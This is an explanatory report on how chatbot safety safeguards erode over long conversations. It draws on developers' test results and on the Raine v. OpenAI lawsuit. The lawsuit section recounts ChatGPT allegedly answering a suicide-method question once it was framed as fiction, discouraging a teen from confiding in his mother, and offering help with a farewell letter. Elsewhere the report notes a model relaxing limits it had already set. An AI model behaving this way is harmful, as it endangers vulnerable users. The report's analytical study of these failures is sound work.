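# Erosion of Chatbot Safeguards over Long Conversations as an Incident Mechanism

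## What it means for a safeguard to erode over a conversation

A chatbot safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful replies or to respond to a crisis. Safeguard erosion means that the chatbot becomes more likely to fail on a request late in a conversation than on a comparable request near the start. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the company published on the day it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. In the example, ChatGPT correctly names a hotline when a user mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it gives the user an answer that breaks OpenAI's own rules.

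Erosion is one possible cause of that sequence. Another is that a long conversation contains more replies, and so more chances for something to go wrong, even if no later reply is riskier than the first.

### Turns, sessions and the context window

A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the chatbot, and a session is one continuous conversation. Researchers count turns differently, which matters when comparing their figures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour, counts a user's message and the reply to it as one turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, number every message separately, so their conversations of "depth 101" contain 51 chatbot replies.

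At every turn, the product supplies the language model afresh with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the newest message, and the model produces its reply from that text. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with windows of between 128,000 and 2 million tokens. If a session outgrows the window, the product has to cut or condense some of the text, which may include an early disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Some products also have a memory feature, which carries selected information from one session into the next.

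### Which safeguards cover the whole conversation

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold self-harm instructions and to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. Anthropic shapes its chatbot Claude through training and a system prompt that includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Trained behaviour can draw on more context than other safeguards because the model that writes the reply has access to everything in the context window. Everything in the window can therefore also influence that behaviour, including the chatbot's own earlier mistakes.

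Classifiers are separate models that label text, and they vary in how much of a conversation they process. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, found that all the companies it reviewed had at least "single-turn" filters, which respond to words or phrases in one message. A filter that processes only one message should label it the same way at turn 2 and at turn 200. It cannot erode, but it will miss any danger that only the surrounding conversation reveals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its rules), proposes replacing a classifier that checks the user's prompt in isolation with one that checks the reply, as the model writes it, in the context of the full conversation. This is meant to catch output that would look harmless by itself.

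Anthropic runs a classifier that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with crisis resources. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner then does not reappear for about two hours. A user whose state worsens forty minutes later gets no second banner, though Claude may still name a helpline in its reply. Someone reading the transcript could mistake this timed pause for erosion of the safeguard.

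Routing sends a message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that a router, which chooses a model based on the conversation's context, would send some exchanges with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). The extra protection can therefore lapse at the next reply, even though the router uses context. Gizmodo later reported that OpenAI had stopped sending sensitive queries to its reasoning model, partly on the grounds that a newer default model handled them better.

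Human reviewers can in principle read a whole conversation, but it must first be flagged to them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a small team reviewing users who appeared to be planning to harm others, and the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns from outside its automated detection, such as user reports.

### Erosion and exposure

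Chatbot refusals depend partly on chance, because most products pick each word with some randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found prompts that the same model refused on one run and answered on another, and estimated that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of them. A safeguard therefore has some chance of failing at every reply in a conversation.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until a death or a breakdown, supplies the notation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied it to chatbots that abandon a correct factual answer under pressure, and it carries over directly to safety. Number the chatbot's replies 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let h(t), the hazard, be the chance that reply t is unsafe given that all earlier replies were safe. The chance of at least one unsafe reply among the first n is then:

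P(n) = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

Suppose the chance of failure at each reply, h(t), stays at 1%. The chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10 replies and about 63% after 100. This growth comes from exposure to more replies, since the hundredth reply is exactly as safe as the first. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, make the same calculation for repeated attempts at one request and get roughly 60% after 90 attempts. They warn that the calculation assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, which may not hold if the user adapts or requests vary in difficulty.

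A safeguard can become more likely to fail over a long conversation even if it does not weaken from turn to turn. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model that has not yet failed has at least some positive probability p of failing at each turn, the probability of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. It also shows that a good training score on single prompts does not limit the risk over a conversation without an assumption about how well those prompts cover the situations that arise in use. A model that fails at every turn can have the same training score as one that never fails.

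Erosion means that h(t) itself rises for comparable requests. Suppose a second chatbot's hazard starts near zero and climbs steadily to 2% by the hundredth reply. Its total chance of failure after 100 replies is about 64%, nearly the same as for the chatbot with a constant 1% hazard. After 10 replies, however, its chance of failure is about 1%, compared with 10% for the constant-hazard chatbot. Detecting erosion therefore requires measurements at several points in the conversation, because the share of long conversations that went wrong can be the same with or without it.

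Showing that a safeguard has eroded also requires comparable requests, which makes much of the evidence hard to interpret. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users told chatbots that they meant to treat themselves and then asked two follow-up questions. Of 4,000 conversations, 71.6% contained at least one unsafe reply, and every model was unsafe more often after the first follow-up than at the opening. But the rate varied with the type of follow-up. Where the first reply had been safe, follow-ups that drew social comparisons got an unsafe answer 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for those about pharmacies or acquiring the drug. Some of the rise may therefore come from what the users asked, and the headline figure doesn't show how much.

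Failures can reverse. In the same data, 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe after the first follow-up returned to a safe reply after the second. A hazard for the first failure excludes these recoveries because it follows each conversation only until it first fails. Some experiments therefore report the safe-response rate instead, which is the share of replies at a given point in the conversation that a judge labels safe.

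Hadeliya and colleagues come closer to isolating length. They gave AI agents the same harmful tasks with increasing amounts of filler text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% with 200,000 tokens of filler, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Length alone therefore doesn't change refusal rates in the same direction for all models. Filler is also a poor substitute for a real conversation because it contains no user distress or persistence and no earlier concessions by the chatbot. Salmani and Lewis included these by having a second model pursue one harmful goal throughout. But as they acknowledge, the number of turns, the accumulated user messages and the chatbot's previous replies all grow together, so their design can show a decline but not which of these caused it.

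### Other explanations for a late failure

Suppose a chatbot handled one request safely at turn 6 and another badly at turn 400. To separate most of the possible causes, testers could send the late request as the opening message of a new session and repeat the early request at turn 400. Both tests need many runs, since a single refusal or failure proves little.

| Cause | Late request opens a new session | Early request repeated at the late point |
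|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Mostly safe | Unsafe more often than at the start |
| The safeguard never covered the case | Unsafe | Safe |
| The developer changed the rules or the model | Unsafe on the new version, safe on the old | May be unsafe on the new version, but equally so as an opening message |
| The user found a framing that got round the safeguard | Unsafe, if the framing fits into one message | Safe |
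| The user's messages became more ambiguous | Answered, as a careful reader without the history might | Safe |

Gaps in a safeguard's coverage are easy to mistake for erosion, because people often reach the uncovered topic late in a conversation. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its first safeguards had focused on acute self-harm. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger, for example, when a user who had not slept for two nights said he was invincible and could drive around the clock. If he says this at turn 300, the failure still comes from the gap in coverage, not from the length of the conversation.

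Changes by the developer matter most when a user's contact with a chatbot lasts for months. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model too agreeable. Versions under one name can also differ widely. In an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation, OpenAI reported scores on a deliberately hard set of mental-health tests of 0.273 for the August 15 version and 0.926 for the October 3 version, where higher is better. A change for the worse would leave a transcript that looks just like erosion. Comparing the date of each reply with the developer's release notes is a way to check for this. OpenAI's notes list an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10, 2026 and the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT three days later. Retirements also make the swaps harder to run, since an outsider may no longer have access to the version that failed.

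Framing, such as a claim to be doing research, is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from erosion. Saltz and Leibowicz describe "multi-turn" degradation partly as a user slowly persuading the model to bypass its rules, so their term covers both. If the research claim gets the answer in a new session, the weakness was there from the start and the user took a while to find it. If the claim works only after two hundred friendly messages, the earlier conversation contributed, and it seems fair to me to define that as erosion. Salmani and Lewis tried to measure changes in the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately. Over long stretches, the simulated user's messages became safer, according to an automated judge, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse, so increasingly blatant requests can't fully explain the decline. They add that a message the judge labels safe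 may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

Ambiguous messages are a different case because a late message may look innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. Clinicians could rate the late message twice, once alone and once with the full history. If they see danger only with the history, the chatbot failed to connect the message to what came before. If they see none either way, there may have been no danger to detect. If the chatbot still responds properly to an explicit statement of intent at the same late point, its crisis response is intact, but it reads indirect signs poorly.

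### One long session or many

In the cases so far, the warning sign and the failure occur in the same session. The early message is usually still in the context window, but the chatbot does not act on it. A user may instead disclose suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask a routine-sounding question in a new session on Thursday. Unless the product carries information over from the first session, the model has no warning to act on, and its safeguard can fail without having weakened.

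The remedies can conflict. Starting a new session removes the history that may have weakened the safeguard, but it also removes the user's disclosure. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that general memory can carry delusions from one conversation to the next and still fail to recognise an escalating pattern of risk. OpenAI's answer in May 2026 was the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and separates from the memory it uses for personalisation. This note addresses the loss of warnings between conversations, but it doesn't by itself stop a safeguard from weakening while the warning is still in the current conversation.

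### Harm and failure mechanism

An incident database is a catalogue of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did, usually compiled from press reports and court filings. A coder, who may be a person or a program, assigns categories and dates to each record. The harm is what happened to someone, such as a death, an injury or a psychotic episode. The failure mechanism is how the system came to fail, such as erosion, a gap in coverage, a bad update or a lost warning.

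A coder cannot infer the mechanism from the harm, or the harm from the mechanism. A death by suicide after months of chatbot use could result from one or more of those mechanisms, or the chatbot's failure may not have caused it. Erosion can also occur without a mental-health crisis. Salmani and Lewis tested two harmful goals, which concerned medical advice and weapons. They offer their results as a possible mechanism and do not claim that known incidents demonstrate it. A coder can often establish the harm from a single news report. Establishing the mechanism requires the full transcript, the model version behind each reply and ideally the two swaps, and outsiders rarely have all three.

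## What developers have admitted, changed and measured

Developers can identify which model version wrote each reply in a failed conversation, and they can repeatedly rerun a request at any point in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some admissions and many test scores about conversations on suicide and self-harm. Few of the scores track a safeguard from turn to turn, so most need some interpretation before they can be used to assess erosion.

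### OpenAI's statement of August 26, 2025

In one paragraph of a long post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It then gave the hotline example. The training itself doesn't change during a conversation, but its effect on the replies weakens. OpenAI hedged throughout, writing that safeguards can "sometimes" be less reliable and that ChatGPT "might eventually" break the rules. It also wrote that it had learned this "over time", so it knew before August 26, but it didn't say how long before.

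In the next paragraph of the post, OpenAI admits a different fault. Some content that its classifiers should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds in response. It did not connect this fault to conversation length, and the fault could occur at the first turn. However, the two faults can combine. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against the model's safety training, so such a reply late in a conversation reaches the user only if the trained refusal and the classifier both fail.

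OpenAI did not say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards fail, why they fail or which models are affected. In the same post, it said GPT-5, by then the default model, had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, but it did not separate long conversations from short ones. A spokesperson repeated the admission the next day in almost the same words, without adding figures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

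OpenAI's statement that safeguards weaken in long interactions is good evidence that the problem exists, because companies seldom volunteer a defect on the day a family sues them over a death. But the statement also partly serves OpenAI's interest, since it implies that most customers' safeguards are fine and that the fault lies in unusual use rather than in the product's basic design. It is almost no help in judging how common the problem is, because it would be equally true if one long conversation in ten went wrong or one in ten thousand.

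### Break reminders, routing and retraining

Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would suggest a break during very long sessions. The reminder directly addresses session length, but it does not change the model or the conversation, so a user who carries on has the same safeguards as before.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to route conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It said these models spend longer working through the context before they answer and, in its tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. By late September OpenAI was testing the system, and some GPT-4o users had objected strongly. Nick Turley told them that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025), but a user who didn't ask might not know that two neighbouring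 replies came from different models. Routing also depends on detecting distress, so if the system misses it earlier in the conversation and a late request looks routine, the original model answers that request.

On October 3, OpenAI updated the default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the model's. OpenAI used the guides to train and grade the model. This training affects every reply, so it doesn't depend on a router detecting a problem, but OpenAI had said that this kind of training may degrade in long conversations.

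In the same post, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

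These estimates measure how many people may need help, not how often ChatGPT failed them or how long they had been talking to it. They are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for an uncommon disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Trusted Contact and safety summaries

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, introduced in May 2026, that can alert someone outside the conversation. It is for adults and is modelled on the alerts that parents of linked teenage accounts could already receive. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.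 A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that mentions self-harm but includes none of the chat.

Trusted Contact can work even if the chatbot's replies have become unsafe, because the monitoring and the reviewers are separate from the model that writes the replies. It doesn't help if the user never nominated a contact or the monitoring misses the danger.

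A model trained for safety reasoning generates safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs from one session to the next. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create a note, how much history it should cover and how long it should remain in use. ChatGPT is supposed to use a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It can then refuse a detail it would normally provide, or steer the user towards help.

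In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Errors matter because the model in a later session may have no other record of what the user disclosed. A note that wrongly records a disclosure could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone who was never at risk, and one that understates a disclosure could make it miss a real danger. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

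### How OpenAI tested the October 2025 model

OpenAI responded most directly to its own admission in its October post. It assembled long conversations based on real-world scenarios, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them. Because these cases were hard, the models should do better in ordinary long conversations.

But the post doesn't define reliability, so the 95% could refer to conversations or to individual replies. If it refers to conversations, one in twenty contained a failure. If it refers to replies, and each had the same independent chance of failing, about 64% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure. The post also doesn't give a score for the same requests in short conversations, so 95% could be a decline from 99% or no decline at all.

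OpenAI tested how safe the August and October versions of GPT-5 remained over the course of long, difficult conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions. OpenAI wrote in the chart's caption that the October version is safer and that "its safety holds up better over long conversations". This is the nearest OpenAI comes to testing for erosion itself. The wording implies that the August version lost more of its safety as conversations went on. If so, the problem OpenAI described in August affected its newest default model as well as GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used.

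The other October results compare versions without regard to length:

- On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader scored the October version at 91% compliance with OpenAI's guides and the August version at 77%.
- Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses to such conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.
- In live traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guides on suicide and self-harm had become 65% less common.

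The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of judgments, so a difference of a few points between models means little. The choice of cases also favors the newer model, because OpenAI built the difficult sets around conversations that its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each failed on a different tenth of all requests, the first would score zero and the second 100% on a test made only of the first model's failures. The estimate from live traffic avoids this problem, but it still relies on OpenAI's ability to detect rare conversations and on its definition of a bad reply.

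A second set of scores shows that such results can be unstable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the October post, reported that the share of acceptable replies in conversations about self-harm intent rose from 0.874 for the earlier version to 0.933 for the October version. On requests for self-harm instructions, it rose from 0.805 to 0.890. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two versions. The October version still led by the same margin on instructions, 0.943 to 0.858, but both versions scored 0.893 on intent. OpenAI did not explain the change.

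According to the November document, these tests are typically very long conversations into which OpenAI has inserted bad replies from earlier models, and the new model writes the next reply. The score therefore measures whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong. It covers only a late point in the conversation, with no earlier score for comparison.

OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.1 models in live use by giving them to some users before the full launch. On suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant performed about as well as its predecessor, but statistical confidence was low because bad replies were too rare for a trial of that size to give a firm result.

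### The May 2026 gains and their missing baselines

When OpenAI introduced safety summaries, it reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the rate of safe responses before or after the change.

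Without one of those rates, nobody can work out how often the system still fails. If the 50% is a relative gain, all of these outcomes fit it:

| Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

A safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by half must have started at or below about 67%. ChatGPT had therefore been failing at least a third of these suicide and self-harm tests before the update and, by the same reasoning, at least 28% of the suicide and self-harm tests that ran across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier failure rates were at least 50% and 39%. None of these limits apply if it meant that failures had fallen by those percentages.

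The tests were deliberately hard, so their results don't carry over to everyday use. They measured whether ChatGPT would recognise that an earlier part of a conversation had changed the meaning of a later request, which is different from erosion in the strict sense.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) extends this line of testing with conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI compared results with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations, and found that it brought significant gains on every set. The main tests were run on the model without such added safeguards, so those scores describe the model rather than the whole product.

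### Scoring every reply

Another weakness of fixed test conversations is that the user's messages are written in advance, so they don't change with the new model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a newer kind of test, in which a realistic but adversarial simulated user continues the conversation by reacting to each answer. OpenAI grades every reply in this test, but only the last one in its standard tests.

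Progress since the admission has not been steady. In the simulations, the share of acceptable replies on self-harm rose from 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, then fell to 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules therefore rose from 2.4% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant as largely comparable, and it saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried GPT-5.5 Instant with real users.

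The share of conversations containing a violation is hard to infer from the share of replies in violation. If each simulated conversation had ten replies, the 8.7% of replies in violation could be concentrated in about 9% of conversations or spread across 87% of them. OpenAI could calculate the share of conversations from the grades it already has. It could also plot the safe-response rate at each turn to show whether later replies were less safe, but the card combines all turns into one number.

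OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test that used ordinary conversations. The company sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply. OpenAI forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of turns.

That estimate avoids the bias of hand-picked hard cases, but it is a weak measure of how a chatbot responds to people in crisis. Most of the turns have nothing to do with mental health, so a chatbot could do badly with the few users in danger and still have a tiny overall failure rate. The method also replaces only the last reply in each conversation. The earlier replies come from GPT-5.5, so the test can't detect problems that GPT-5.6 Sol's own replies would have caused over many turns.

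### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

Anthropic made no comparable admission in its December 2025 post on user wellbeing, though it observed that a model's behaviour sometimes changes over a conversation as the user shares more. It also published results from three tests on suicide and self-harm, all run without the system prompt that Claude has in Anthropic's app.

| Model | Appropriate reply to a single high-risk message | Appropriate handling of a multi-turn scenario | Appropriate continuation of an older, troubled conversation |
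|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Much of the drop from the first column to the second could occur because longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, rather than because its safeguards erode. If Opus 4.1 failed on 2.8% of replies throughout, with each failure independent of the others, it would get through a 20-reply conversation without a failure about 57% of the time. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate of 1.4% would produce its multi-turn score after about 11 replies. Anthropic doesn't say how long the test conversations were. It also applied different standards in the multi-turn test, marking a model down for failing to ask clarifying questions or for pushing resources on the user too insistently.

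For the third test, Anthropic had a newer model take over partway through real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. The newer model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction. Opus 4.5 changed direction in 91% of cases. This is encouraging evidence about recovery, but Anthropic notes that the test doesn't measure how often Claude would do well in conversations it handled from the start.

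Recovery also depends on the type of failure. Anthropic used the same technique to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a broad set of older conversations not selected for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to training. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which its testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

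Anthropic has been more candid about weaknesses in its newer system cards. In June 2026, it acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, had regressed in some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It said that changes to its app's system prompt had largely dealt with the problem.

A later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports the effect of that prompt. Anthropic had another Claude model play users from descriptions written by its policy experts, and counted a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the new model succeeded in 60% of conversations (±14 points) without a system prompt and 94% (±7 points) with the app's prompt. Without the prompt, it replied harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages. A company that builds its own chatbot on the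 model therefore can't assume it will match the 94% success rate in conversations unless it adds similar instructions.

Exposure alone is a less plausible explanation here. At a constant failure rate of 0.7% per reply, conversations would have to run to about 73 replies before the share without a failure fell to 60%. Unless the test conversations were that long, the stricter standard, harder requests or erosion must explain part of the gap. The standard certainly contributed. Anthropic's experts faulted the model for sometimes acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief and for validating users' fears about seeking help, but they found such statements only in replies that discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. Failing this test is therefore very different from supplying instructions.

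Anthropic revises these tests between cards, and scores for the same model shift when it does, so the gap between Opus 4.5's 86% and the 60% also does not show that Claude had become less safe. Within the newer card, the results without a system prompt range from 54% for Mythos 5 to 69% for Opus 5, with overlapping margins of error.

Anthropic's clearest evidence of erosion comes from reviewers who read transcripts of its multi-turn tests in other areas of harm. They found that the new model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn" and was somewhat more open than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. Anthropic wrote that these patterns weren't pervasive and that the app's system prompt partly corrected them, but it listed sustaining judgments over a long conversation as an area for improvement. It didn't report how often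 the model relaxed a line or at which turn.

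## What lawsuits and chat transcripts show

Developers' test scores mostly combine many conversations into one figure. Lawsuits quote one person's messages over weeks or months, often with dates, so they can show the order of events, which the scores can't. But lawyers choose the quotations, and OpenAI disputes much of what its opponents infer from them.

The public account in *Raine v. OpenAI* is unusually detailed. Matthew and Maria Raine found their son's chatbot conversations on his devices after his death. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, and amended their complaint that October.

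### The family's account of Adam Raine's conversations

According to *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and numb. The chatbot explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings further. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not suggest talking to a mental health professional.

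In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming when his anxiety was bad. The quoted reply expressed sympathy and presented such thoughts as common among anxious people, but did not mention a helpline or suggest professional help. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) dates his conversations about suicide from January 2025, a month after this message.

The family alleges that by January the conversations had turned to suicide methods. According to the complaint, ChatGPT supplied information, "sometimes adding perfunctory crisis resources", and kept answering as he asked for more. On March 10 he asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it replied that he was describing suicidal ideation. When he wrote that he was about to end his life, it gently suggested reaching out for help and then continued the conversation.

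The exchange closest to OpenAI's own example of a late failure took place around March 21. ChatGPT at first resisted a question about a method and gave crisis resources. Adam Raine then said the question was for a fictional character, and ChatGPT answered it. The family stresses that ChatGPT had mentioned fiction as a possible purpose shortly before.

He told ChatGPT about suicide attempts on March 22, 24 and 27, and the complaint counts an episode of self-injury on April 4 as a fourth. On March 27, ChatGPT warned him that his life could be in danger and suggested medical attention. The family alleges that a few hours later it advised him not to confide in his mother. On April 4, it gave first-aid advice, then backed down when he made light of his injuries.

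According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed his plans approvingly in April and offered to help him write a letter to his parents. He died on April 11. The family alleges that in the last exchange, a few hours before his mother found him, ChatGPT assessed his preparations and openly acknowledged their purpose.

The complaint's opening summary puts the offer to help with the letter five days before his death, but its detailed chronology puts it on April 10, the day before he died. The four-day difference hardly affects the legal claims, but it matters for working out which safeguard failed first.

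### Message volumes and the system's own flags

Adam Raine's family alleges that his use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. Elsewhere the complaint gives a peak of more than 650 messages a day, which probably counts both sides of the conversation. His average time on ChatGPT allegedly rose from under an hour a day in December to 3.7 hours a day in March.

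OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages and images for harmful content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. The complaint attributes these figures to OpenAI's systems but does not explain how the family's lawyers obtained them.

A tenfold rise in flags is a good argument that OpenAI should have noticed a user in danger, but it is much weaker evidence of erosion because the number of messages rose by a similar factor. If "a few dozen" means 35 messages a day, two or three flags a week amount to about 1% of messages, as do twenty flags a week at 300 messages a day. These rough figures compare December's flags with January's volume, but they suggest that the signs of danger may have multiplied mainly because there was more conversation. The flags also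 describe the content of messages, so a user's message could have been flagged even if the chatbot's reply was safe.

The family alleges two further faults that don't depend on conversation length. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, despite the flags. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, received a self-harm score of 0%. If the reported score is accurate, the classifier failed to recognise one image, and it could have made the same mistake on the first day. A person who knew the preceding months of conversation would have had little doubt about what the photograph showed.

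### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal (2025). In the filing, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. The amended complaint itself quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides therefore seem to agree that his risk began long before he used ChatGPT, but they disagree about what ChatGPT added to it.

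OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use by repeatedly disguising his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

The count of referrals is OpenAI's most important factual claim, but a total doesn't show when they were given. Suppose ChatGPT gave 100 referrals and each followed one of the 377 flagged messages. If 60 came after the first 100 flags and 40 after the other 277, the referral rate fell from 60% to 14%, which would be a striking sign of erosion. If 27 came after the first 100 flags and 73 after the rest, the rate stayed at about 26–27%. OpenAI could calculate the real split from the logs. According to Storyboard18, OpenAI counted the referrals over about nine months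 of use, roughly two months longer than the period the family describes.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not check this claim. On December 17, OpenAI added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision on the rest.

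### The alleged rule changes

In its opening summary, the August version of *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) blames design features such as memory, flattery and constant availability. The October version adds a claim that OpenAI twice loosened its rules on suicide.

From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, a model discussing mental health should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources when applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". When OpenAI revised the document on February 12, 2025, it left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on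 taking extra care in risky situations. The family acknowledges that the revised document still said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

The family reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted definition covers only content that promotes or depicts it. A teenager who says he finds the thought of suicide calming is not clearly asking for such content, so the old rule might not have produced a refusal in December 2024. A flat refusal is also not obviously the best answer to someone in distress. The complaint cites an open letter in which clinicians asked instead for an immediate reply that says the chatbot is not human and directs the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

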